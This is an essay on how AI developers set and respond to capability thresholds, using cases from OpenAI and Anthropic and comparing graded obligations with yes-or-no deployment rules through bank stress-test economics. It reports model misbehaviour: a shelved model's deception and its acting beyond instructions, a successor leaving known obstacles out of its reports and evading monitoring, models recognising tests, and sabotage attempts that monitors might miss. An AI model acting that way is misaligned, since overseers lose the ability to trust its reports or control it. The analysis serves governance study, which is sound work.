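| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
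| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's written rule was all-or-nothing, but the company applied it more like a graded obligation. It stopped some work, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and let other projects resume one at a time as they met the new requirements.

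OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. It estimates that monitoring the models takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

The rating depended on judgement because an existing test had stopped being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser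 and operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's staff could have argued that one browser and one operating system don't qualify. They still judged that the model had crossed the threshold, which is the best evidence in these cases that a developer will accept a finding about its own model that goes against its interests.

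However, OpenAI controlled when the finding took effect. It formally rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, four days after restarting the large training run. Astra was therefore never officially rated Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. But OpenAI had already paused work based on its preliminary finding, when it could have waited for more tests.

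It is also unclear how much the threshold contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it had paused training for two weeks to secure its systems. If the break-in alone would have led OpenAI to pause, the threshold had little effect.

OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. In one set of tests, the company gave models a hard hacking task and a tempting opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, argued that results like this may be misleading, because Astra was unusually good at recognising tests and might have behaved well because it was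 being tested. Another commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, doubted that pauses in training would matter much if OpenAI could train most of the next version within a week.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

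This was a verdict, but Jain's explanation was about the model's behavior, not how dangerous its abilities were. OpenAI had just released a model rated Critical, so a Critical rating alone would not have stopped this one. OpenAI has published a definition of Critical but gave no comparable threshold for acceptable deception. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether a slightly more honest model would have passed.

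OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October the company had planned for. It was still selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Shelving the model would have been much harder if OpenAI had had nothing comparable on sale, or had expected to need another year to replace it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6, which was already on sale, on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for reporting its results plainly, but argues that similar scores from more capable models mean safety is losing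 ground.

Those comparisons are with GPT-6, which OpenAI had released, rather than GPT-6.1, which it had rejected for deception. They therefore don't show whether OpenAI fixed the deception or judged GPT-6.1's successor more leniently.

Outside testing did lead OpenAI to fix a specific weakness before the November release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with one layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. OpenAI in effect got a second try, much as Bank of America did in 2014, although the bank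 had to meet a publicly known minimum.

### Giving the most dangerous abilities to fewer people

Developers have also released models with limits on who can use them and for what. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

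None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy concerns people using a model to hack. If that was also true of the policy in April, no threshold required the company to restrict Mythos Preview, and the size of the jump at a threshold can't explain why it did so.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed from a threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. OpenAI limited the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people doing defensive work. It also set the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

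The company tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of other filters and monitoring. The improvement is large, but Astra would still fail a rule that required the model alone to refuse 95%.

Restricting access costs a developer less than withholding the model, because most customers never ask for help with a cyberattack. The developer therefore has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. Restricting access protects less well against a model that causes harm without being asked, so OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

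### Changing the rule instead of the model

An AI company can move the thresholds for its models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, whereas a bank near a size threshold can slow its growth but can't change the threshold.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk, Fortune (2025) reported. After that, a model could become much more persuasive without reaching any threshold in the framework. OpenAI included manipulation again in the risk tiers it wrote to comply with the EU's code.

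Critics also objected to the new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. The objection is reasonable even with the conditions OpenAI attached, because the clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards when competitors are careless, which is when a threshold is most useful.

Anthropic made the larger change. These are its positions before and after February 2026:

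| | May 2025 | After the February 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold, or might have | "we are required to implement a higher level" of protection | Anthropic sets out its own plans and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| The safeguards are not adequate | No training or deployment | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic's reason was competition from less careful developers. Long before this revision, around the time of the Opus 4 release, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* described the core of such policies as a commitment not to release a model that is too risky until the company has reduced the risk. Anthropic later gave up that commitment as a general rule.

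Nine months after the revision, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Under its old promise, it could not have trained or deployed the model without adequate safeguards. The revision had removed that restriction, the most burdensome consequence of reaching the threshold, and the new policy instead required research, monitoring and reports.

One would expect a company to act this way if it saw that crossing a threshold would suddenly bring heavy obligations. But Anthropic's own explanation predicts the same behavior, because stopping hurts a company mainly when its competitors don't stop. The two explanations would predict different behavior only if Anthropic faced such a threshold with no close competitor, which has not happened.

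OpenAI's 2026 revision may turn out stricter. In August the company had to write the missing safeguard requirements for Critical models while applying them to Astra. It then said it would rewrite the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release. Changing a rule near a threshold doesn't always loosen it, because the first version may have been unfinished.

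### Do developers keep training runs below the legal compute thresholds?

A developer could also avoid some legal duties by training a model with slightly less computing power, as banks did by staying just under $10 billion of assets. The release decisions above provide no evidence of whether developers do this, because they all concern flagship models that the companies had already trained.

To detect this kind of avoidance, a researcher would have to look for bunching just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. This is harder than it was for banks, which report their assets every quarter, because outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a developer used. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used anything from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵. Such errors would spread a sharp cluster below the EU's threshold across both sides of it. A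 large number of models below the threshold would not prove avoidance either, since developers have good commercial reasons to build small models that are cheap to run.

Staying below a legal compute threshold would also free a company from only some of its duties. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal compliance document, does not depend on those thresholds, so a small model that turned out to be very good at hacking could still reach the framework's High or Critical level.

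### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

If a rule applies only when a developer releases a model, the developer can avoid it by using the model only internally. By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. One proposal under consideration at both companies was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

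The anonymous sources described a debate rather than a decision, but the proposal shows why a ban on release may be a weaker penalty than it looks. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to its developer if released, and $200 million if used only for the developer's own research. A ban on release costs the developer $300 million. If the model comes to do much of the research, and internal use becomes worth $450 million, the same ban costs only $50 million. The developer then has less reason to make the model safe enough to release, just when it is relying on the model more.

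The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a rule about deployment would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Jain made a similar point about OpenAI when explaining why it had shelved GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so its promise about deployment does not cover a High model that never leaves the company. The EU's code, California's law and Google DeepMind's framework all cover some internal use.

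Some people in the debate favoured a version in which the companies would keep the model itself but sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. This makes "internal" harder to define. A pharmaceutical company might pay for drug designs from a model it could never query directly, and whether the developer had deployed that model would depend on how the rule defined "deployed".

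### Caution, cost, publicity or competition?

When crossing a threshold requires little of a developer, one that is cautious and one that wants to avoid burdens will act the same way, so the early crossings of 2025 don't show which motive applied. Thresholds that require a lot are more informative, but there are only two clear cases. OpenAI accepted the Critical rating for Astra and paused some of its work, which suggests caution. Before it met the research threshold, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop, which suggests that it wanted to avoid the burden. In both cases, the company decided what the threshold would require of it.

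Publicity probably had some influence on how developers acted. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and called its approach to biosecurity "industry-leading". A Critical rating in cybersecurity may even attract customers, because it is evidence of the model's capability. But publicity is a poor explanation for why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The company confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and would more likely have announced it first if it had wanted credit.

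Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing its policy, and competition may also explain why OpenAI's pause was so short. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company felt great urgency to prepare for similar development elsewhere, Axios reported. Several employees of frontier AI companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. They have seen more than outsiders, but they were predicting what executives would do, and OpenAI had given up a planned release two months earlier.

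There are too few cases to measure any of these motives. If developers with no particular motive put borderline models above the threshold half the time, three independent decisions would all go that way one time in eight. The decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 would therefore not be remarkable even if they were independent, and they weren't, because OpenAI explicitly followed its ChatGPT agent decision when it rated GPT-5. Alvero and colleagues, by contrast, had eight years of quarterly data on banks.

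The known cases are also a biased sample, since companies announced them or journalists uncovered them. A developer that removed a dangerous skill during training, or stopped improving a model just short of a threshold, would have no reason to publish anything. To find out how common such cases are, someone would need the companies' internal records for models they judged to be below a threshold, including earlier test results and any tests they chose not to count.

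## Choosing between graded obligations and a yes-or-no deployment decision

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what their own thresholds would require. A legislature setting these requirements for every developer would have to choose between obligations that increase with a test result and a single decision on whether the developer may deploy the model. Some of the arguments about this choice apply only to certain kinds of models, so it helps to test them on three hypothetical cases.

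- The hosted model runs on its developer's own servers, and customers pay for access. Each version is better at hacking than the last.
- The developer of the open-weight model wants to publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Tests cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon.
- The internal model never leaves its developer, which uses it to write code and run experiments on the company's computers.

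### Small errors should have small effects

Supporters of graded obligations argue that because AI test scores are noisy, a few points gained or lost by chance shouldn't decide whether a developer may sell a product.

This assumes that danger also rises gradually. If a model that scores 62 could shut down a power grid and one that scores 59 could not, three points should make a large difference. But a regulator is unlikely to know where such a jump lies. Suppose harm jumps by $1 billion at some score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70. Each point in that range then adds $50 million ($1 billion ÷ 20) to the expected harm, so the regulator's best estimate of the danger rises gradually even though the actual danger jumps.

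Graded duties suit the hosted model, because reports of misuse after release show whether the score was about right, and the developer can adjust its safeguards. Nobody can make that correction once the weights are public. Bias is the bigger worry with the internal model, because the only people who see its scores may work for the developer. Grading also helps only when errors are small. If a test understates a model's ability by 30 points, a rule requiring two days of testing per point will require 60 days too few.

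### Cliffs distort conduct

Banks kept their assets just under $10 billion, and AI developers could similarly keep a model's score just under a threshold. How much that matters depends on how they do it. The developer of the open-weight model might remove virology papers from its training data, which would make the model less dangerous. Or it might train the model to refuse questions like those in the test, which achieves little if someone can retrain the published weights to answer them. A regulator can distinguish the two by testing a retrained copy. If obligations rise sharply at release, the developer of the internal model has a reason not to release it.

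Firms also game graded obligations. According to commentary from Informa Connect, banks hire people to find ways around any capital formula once it is stable, and stress tests unsettled them more because the scenario kept changing. An AI regulator could likewise change its test tasks every year to make them harder to game. This is harder to do with graded obligations, because the regulator has to keep scores comparable from year to year along the whole scale, while for a yes-or-no decision it has to recalibrate only the pass mark.

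A few steps may be good enough for a graded obligation. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) shows that under particular conditions the best pollution charge is a smooth schedule with infinitely many steps. However, firms at different points on that schedule pay different rates for their last unit of pollution, so the same total reduction costs more than it would at a single rate. Very fine steps also add little if an AI test can't reliably distinguish a score of 59 from a score of 62.

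### Regulators hesitate to use a very large penalty

If a ban would cost a developer $300 million but the regulator has only a 5% chance of imposing it, the expected cost is $15 million. Sixty days of outside testing might cost $30 million, but if the regulator has a 90% chance of requiring it, the expected cost is $27 million, so the smaller penalty deters more.

There is some evidence of this hesitation. The Fed usually let banks that failed CCAR keep paying their existing dividends, and OpenAI turned its promise to halt work on a Critical model into a partial pause.

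Regulators don't have to decide whether to apply an automatic rule, but they can still weaken the rule itself if they are reluctant to let it take effect, as they did in March 2020 when they softened the payout limits. They could amend a graded rule in the same way when it is about to impose painful restrictions.

Regulators would probably hesitate most to ban the hosted model if many companies used it to find flaws in their own software, since a ban would take it away from defenders as well as attackers. A ban on publishing weights is easier to impose, because the developer can still sell access to the model. Banning the internal model could stop most of a company's research, and officials might be reluctant to do that even if they knew enough to justify it.

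### Safeguards come in degrees

The developer of the hosted model could offer the model's hacking abilities to 100 vetted organisations, then to 10,000, then to everyone. The developer of the internal model could limit which computers the model can reach and have people review more of its work. A regulator who can only allow or forbid deployment cannot use these options.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that obligations grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Tests before release would serve as a baseline for continuous outside assessment. Exposure is a useful addition to a test score because far more people could misuse a model with a billion users than one with a thousand.

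Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast series from 2025, gives another reason to look beyond the model. When Microsoft asked experts in several fields where they set risk thresholds, those from single-purpose fields such as aviation could answer fairly quickly, but those in genome editing and nanoscience could not, because the risk depended on how people used the technology. AI is closer to these general-purpose fields.

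The developer of the open-weight model has fewer options. It could first run the model as a hosted service for a few months or publish a weaker version. Once it publishes the weights, it can't restrict access or monitor accounts.

### Half a safeguard may give no protection

Supporters of a yes-or-no decision doubt that a moderately strong safeguard is worth much. Suppose an attacker needs only one useful answer from a model and can keep rewording the question. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the attacker's overall chances are as follows.

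| Chance that one attempt gets through | At least one success in 50 attempts | At least one success in 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| 5% | 92% | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |

A filter that stops 80% of attempts is almost useless against someone who will try 50 times, and one that stops 95% is not much better. A developer that improved its filter from 80% to 95% would seem to deserve lighter obligations, but the public would be hardly any safer from such a person.

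The last column answers this objection. If the developer of the hosted model notices suspicious requests and closes the account after five attempts, the same 95% filter cuts the attacker's chance of success to 23%. The attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time and may attract attention. Partial safeguards can therefore be valuable in combination, although a score for one of them may be a poor measure of the protection they give together.

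Closing a user's account does not stop them from using a copy of the open-weight model they have already downloaded. For the internal model, the attacker may be the model itself. A monitor that catches 95% of sabotage attempts would soon expose a model that made repeated attempts, but a single attempt would still have a 5% chance of getting past the monitor.

### Some decisions cannot be undone

Suppose a model is worth $100 million to the public if it is harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it has a dangerous ability. Three more months of testing would find the ability, but the delay would cost $10 million. If the model is dangerous and hosted, the developer can withdraw it after $100 million of harm, whereas public weights can't be withdrawn and the harm reaches $10 billion.

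| | Release now | Test for three more months |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = $90 million | 0.95 × 100 − 10 = $85 million |
| Open-weight model | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −$405 million | 0.95 × 100 − 10 = $85 million |

A rule based only on test scores would treat a hosted model and an open-weight model with identical results alike, even though it makes sense to release the hosted model at once and wait before releasing the open-weight one.

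This is a good argument for strictness about open weights, but it supports delaying a release better than forbidding it. Delay is valuable because the developer may learn something, and a duty to test for longer is a graded obligation. Forbidding release makes sense if more testing would not settle the question, or if the possible harm is so large that even a small remaining doubt is too much. Holding back also prevents less harm if a competitor publishes equally capable weights, though developers have an obvious interest in exaggerating how likely that is.

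Hosting does not make every harm reversible either. The developer can switch off a hosted model but can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. For the internal model, the developer can resume a paused training run later, but the damage could be lasting if thieves stole the model's weights or it broke into other companies' systems.

### A clear line is easier to enforce and harder to bargain down

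A regulator can sometimes check whether a firm has met a standard much more easily than it can measure how far the firm is from meeting it. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to make sure a mine uses a particular technology to prevent it. Similarly, anyone can see whether a developer has published a model's weights, but only an expert could judge whether the developer's monitoring is twice as good as last year's.

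Weitzman also suggests that if an agency can adjust a charge but only the legislature can change a limit, the charge is more flexible but may carry a greater risk of "caving in to special interest groups". Under graded obligations, a developer can ask for a slightly lower rate or a slightly shorter test, and no single concession looks important.

A developer gains more from successfully disputing a yes-or-no decision than a graded obligation, because a few points on an evaluation can determine whether it may release the model at all. Most AI thresholds also rely on words such as "significantly", which leave plenty of room for dispute. When a model is used only inside the company, outsiders can't observe whether it has crossed a threshold, so a yes-or-no rule is no easier to enforce than a graded one.

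A strict test before release can also draw effort away from checks after release. In the last episode of its series, Microsoft reports that companies do not always carry out the follow-up testing that drug regulators require after a medicine goes on sale. The experts it consulted blamed the emphasis on approval before sale and regulators' limited resources. Software companies face less testing before sale and rely more on outsiders who find and report flaws, sometimes for payment. The loss of later checks is a serious objection to a strict pre-release test for the hosted model, because its users and tools will keep changing.

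### A slope can become a price for taking risk

If a developer can take any risk as long as it accepts more testing, it may add risk whenever doing so is worth more than the testing costs. Suppose competition makes 20 more points of hacking ability worth $100 million. If each point requires two more days of testing at $0.5 million per day, the extra testing costs $20 million, so the developer pays for it and deploys a more dangerous model.

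Banks can also take on more risk in this way, but they must then hold more capital, which would absorb some of the extra losses. Forty days of testing would not absorb any losses, and would help only if the testers found flaws and the developer fixed them. A graded rule for AI should therefore require tighter security or narrower access as a model's ability rises, and use delays or fees sparingly.

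The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer would meet its obligation once, before publication, but the risk would last as long as anyone kept a copy.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, point out that a fixed limit is equivalent to a charge that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. If the limit is a risk score of 60, the developer of a model that scores 59 pays nothing for the risk the model creates.

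### When a limit works better than a charge

Weitzman compares setting a price for each unit of something with ordering a fixed quantity. For an AI developer, a unit might be one percentage point in the share of attacks its safeguards block. The regulator could reward each additional point, much as with a graded obligation, or require a certain level, as with a yes-or-no decision.

If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, a reward per point and a fixed requirement would give the same result. They differ because the developer discovers costs that the regulator can only estimate. Suppose each extra point costs $2 million more than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of the cost per point is equally likely to be $4 million too high or too low. With a reward per point, the developer ends up 2 points (4 ÷ 2) above the regulator's target if safeguards cost less than estimated,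 and 2 points below it if they cost more. With a fixed requirement, the developer meets the target exactly in both cases, even if a different level would have been better.

Weitzman's formula, with the signs written out for this example, is:

advantage of the price = variance of the cost error × (a − b) ÷ (2 × a²)

Here a = 2 is how fast the cost of another point rises, b is how fast the value of another point falls, and the variance is 4 × 4 = 16.

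| How fast the value of another point falls (b) | Advantage of the price | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per point | 16 × (2 − 1) ÷ 8 = $2 million | Price |
| $6 million per point | 16 × (2 − 6) ÷ 8 = −$8 million | Fixed requirement |

A fixed requirement is better when falling slightly short would do great harm and going further would bring little benefit. One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes, where too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless. The open-weight model fits this pattern if novices suddenly become able to make a weapon once the model reaches a certain level of biological ability. The hosted model fits it less well if its misuse would consist of many separate attacks, because each improvement in its safeguards would then prevent a few more of them.

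The possibility of catastrophe alone does not make a limit better than a price. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. The damage depends on gases accumulated over many years, so one year's emissions have little effect on the harm from the next tonne. Another week of hosted access to an AI model may similarly have little effect on the harm from further access, but publishing the model's weights is a single large step.

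Weitzman also found that prices have a greater advantage when many firms have independent costs, because firms with lower costs then make more of the improvements. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar methods, so this added advantage is probably small.

Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman allows only a single price. A regulator could instead set a schedule of charges equal to the expected harm at each level, so that the charge rises faster where harm does. A developer that knows its own costs will then choose the best level that the available information allows. Kaplow and Shavell also argue that if danger jumps at some unknown score, the charge should rise gradually across the range where the jump might be, contrary to the common view that uncertainty about harm favours a fixed limit.

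The result holds only if someone can estimate the expected harm. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, a 1% chance justifies a charge of $5 billion and a 0.1% chance justifies $0.5 billion. Kaplow and Shavell would average the possibilities, but no existing test can establish which probabilities to include. Their calculation also gives no extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. Finally, it concerns taxes, which the government can spend on something else, whereas no one gains from a day of unnecessary delay.

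### What to tell investors is a different question

Some economists find, in their models, that pass/fail is the best form for the bank stress test results a regulator gives investors. Those models don't cover what the regulator should require of a bank.

Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, model banks that suffer an extra loss if their resources fall below a critical level. A bank can avoid that risk by selling its assets, but investors will pay only what they think the assets are worth. For example, suppose four banks have assets worth 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and the critical level is 1. If the regulator reveals nothing, investors offer each bank the average, 0.85, which is below the critical level. If it reveals everything, the two weakest banks still fall short. But if it gives the top three the same passing grade, investors offer each of them the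 average of the three, exactly 1, and all three are safe.

The regulator has deliberately passed a bank whose strength is only 0.7. Passing it makes sense because the investors' money protects the bank. A safety regulator could not do the same with AI, because grouping a dangerous model with two harmless ones does not make it less dangerous.

Even for banks, the result depends on several assumptions, including that banks don't know their own strength. If they do, the strongest may refuse to sell at an average price, and the regulator may need more than two grades. Under other conditions, the regulator should publish all its results or none.

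*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies how a regulator can prevent a run. Many investors, each with some private information, decide whether to put money into a bank, which defaults if too few invest. The regulator assumes that they will react in the worst way its announcement allows. A pass or fail is the best announcement if investors tend to expect one another to be confident whenever the bank is strong. Investors then learn from a pass that the bank will survive, but not how strong it is. Without that link between the bank's strength and investors' expectations, the regulator may be able to save more banks by revealing more.

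Losing investors' confidence doesn't make an AI model dangerous, so an AI regulator has no bank-style run to prevent. A regulator can also separate what it publishes from what it requires. Under CCAR, the Fed published exact capital ratios but still gave each bank a pass-or-fail verdict. An AI regulator could do the reverse, announcing only that a model had passed while giving its developer graded obligations.

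### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank with $5 billion of spare capital can lose that much on mortgages, fraud or a cyberattack and still repay its depositors. A capital requirement can therefore be useful even if supervisors predicted the wrong crisis. An AI regulator, by contrast, has to identify the right danger, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses will not stop a model from breaking into another company's computers.

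Each extra dollar of capital also absorbs another dollar of losses, but an extra safeguard may not add protection. Suppose a developer uses three filters that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same 10% of attacks get past every filter, the second and third filters add no protection.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal covering models that companies use internally, comes closest to copying the bank rules. Safeguards would tighten automatically based on computing power at risk, accumulated hours of attack testing and a score for how robustly the model is aligned. The proposal compares this to the way risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank needs. But a developer can't draw on past testing when something goes wrong, as a bank can draw on capital. There is also no established way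 to calculate how many hours of testing should offset a doubling of computing power.

Governments could also repair much of what the bank tests revealed. In 2009 the federal deposit insurer was guaranteeing bank funding and the Treasury had promised capital, as Barr recalled in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025). Judge writes that the benefits and challenges of stress tests vary with the conditions in which regulators run them. An AI regulator could prepare for the hosted model by giving software companies time to fix the flaws the model finds. The open-weight model would require defences against a biological attack, which take much longer to build.

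*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also proposes similar preparation. Companies would report dangerous abilities to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to the people who have to defend against those abilities.

Microsoft, which consulted Judge and experts from seven other fields, draws a looser lesson from banking. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity tests, as tests that may be more useful for informing people about risk than for triggering enforcement. That describes the European stress tests fairly well, but US results have helped set a legal capital requirement since 2020. Microsoft also develops AI, so it has an interest in tests that don't trigger enforcement. Its other main conclusion is that early design choices are hard to undo, which is a good reason to give either kind of AI rule an expiry date.

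Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes borrowing an institution from finance rather than a formula. The industry would fund a self-regulatory body, supervised by the government, like those that oversee stock exchanges and brokers. The body could pay market wages and set safety requirements that apply before deployment. It could administer either graded obligations or a yes-or-no rule, but its expertise would matter more for graded obligations, because officials would have to judge how much protection each safeguard gives. The paper acknowledges that the industry might capture the body.

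### A graded zone below a hard stop

A regulator can also combine graded obligations with a yes-or-no limit. Bank rules do this by restricting payouts more tightly as a bank's capital falls further into the buffer, and by setting a firm minimum beneath it. For AI, the required safeguards would increase as a model became more capable, and above some level of capability the developer could not deploy it.

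Kaplow and Shavell credit Roberts and Spence with showing in 1976 that combining a single-rate charge with a limit works better than using either alone. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), Weitzman looked for the best schedule of rewards when a regulator is uncertain about costs and benefits.

A ban would have to work differently for each of the three models. The hosted model could face graded obligations across a wide range of evaluation results, with a ban only if no available combination of safeguards was good enough. For the open-weight model, the graded obligations have to come before publication, for example as a period of hosted use and tests of retrained copies, and the decision to publish is then yes or no. For the internal model, the ban would have to apply to further training or to certain uses, such as building its successor.

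Developers would still have a reason to avoid the stop. If the obligations at the top of the graded zone cost $50 million and a ban costs $300 million, being banned costs a developer another $250 million. The regulator may want that incentive if developers respond by limiting what their models can do. If they adjust the test instead, the regulator has the same problem as under a pass/fail rule, though it can concentrate its audits on models near the stop.

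The graded zone could also weaken the stop, because a developer that has met every earlier requirement will have spent a great deal by the time it reaches the stop and will have customers waiting. OpenAI's framework was already a mixed rule, with a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI may have been right that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but the halt had become another graded requirement. A stop is more likely to hold if someone other than the developer decides when to lift it.

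It is also hard to decide what level of risk should block deployment. Bank regulators had decades of loss data when they set minimum capital requirements, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A threshold set too low would deprive the public of useful models, while one set too high would so rarely block a model that the rule would be a graded one in practice.

A rule could reduce this difficulty by making the stop depend on what the developer can show instead of on a score. The developer could not publish the open-weight model until it had shown that even a retrained copy would not significantly help a novice make a weapon, and an inconclusive test would count against release. This would block some harmless models, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. That may be justified for open weights, but for the hosted model it would often mean giving up useful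 work to prevent harm that the developer could have contained.

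## Drafting a graded rule for an AI evaluation: a worked example

This example shows how a legislature might write graded obligations that apply below a hard stop. The rule and all its thresholds and amounts are invented. It covers one dangerous ability, carrying out cyberattacks, which a test scores from 0 to 100.

1. An independent laboratory tests each frontier model before its developer first deploys it, and files an official score. "Deploy" includes large-scale use inside the company.
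2. Below 40, the developer has only the duties that apply to every frontier model.
3. From 40 to 70, further duties grow with the score.
4. Above 70, the developer may not deploy the model until an independent verifier confirms that its safeguards work.
5. The duties apply as soon as the laboratory files the score, and an appeal does not suspend them.
6. A substantially changed model needs a new score.

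The draft rule assumes a test whose score rises with the real danger. In criticising a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that even cyber and biological abilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and warned against displacing state laws before the federal system can work. The same objection applies to the draft rule, so a legislature should keep its existing rules in force until it has a usable test.

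### Which duties can grow

| Duty | Specimen amount (invented) | How it can fail | What an overseer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for outside testing | 2 days per point above 40 | Testers find flaws that nobody fixes | The last test report lists the same flaws as the first |
| Monitoring | Staff review 3% of flagged sessions per point above 40 | Reviewers rush | Staff miss fake attacks that the overseer has planted |
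| Insurance cover | $10 million per point above 40 | The policy excludes the likeliest losses | Premiums hardly rise with the score |
| Vetted access to hacking abilities | From 40, identified users; from 50, registered organisations; from 60, approved security teams | Customers share or resell accounts | One account is active in many places at once |
| Security of the model's weights | From 40, protection against lone hackers; from 50, criminal groups; from 60, state-backed hackers | The controls exist only on paper | Hired intruders get in |

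The first three duties are set as amounts, so they can rise with every point. Access and security have to rise in steps, because a developer can't adopt a fraction of a security level.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, supports setting safeguards in steps. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the protections each level requires, as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs.

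A stepped rule can also add the wrong duties as risk rises. According to Bengio and colleagues, the chipmaker NVIDIA gives models a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2, engineers document the test results. At 4, a business unit's leader must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at 5 an independent committee must do so. A higher score mostly adds paperwork and requires more senior approval, so it does not necessarily bring stronger protection.

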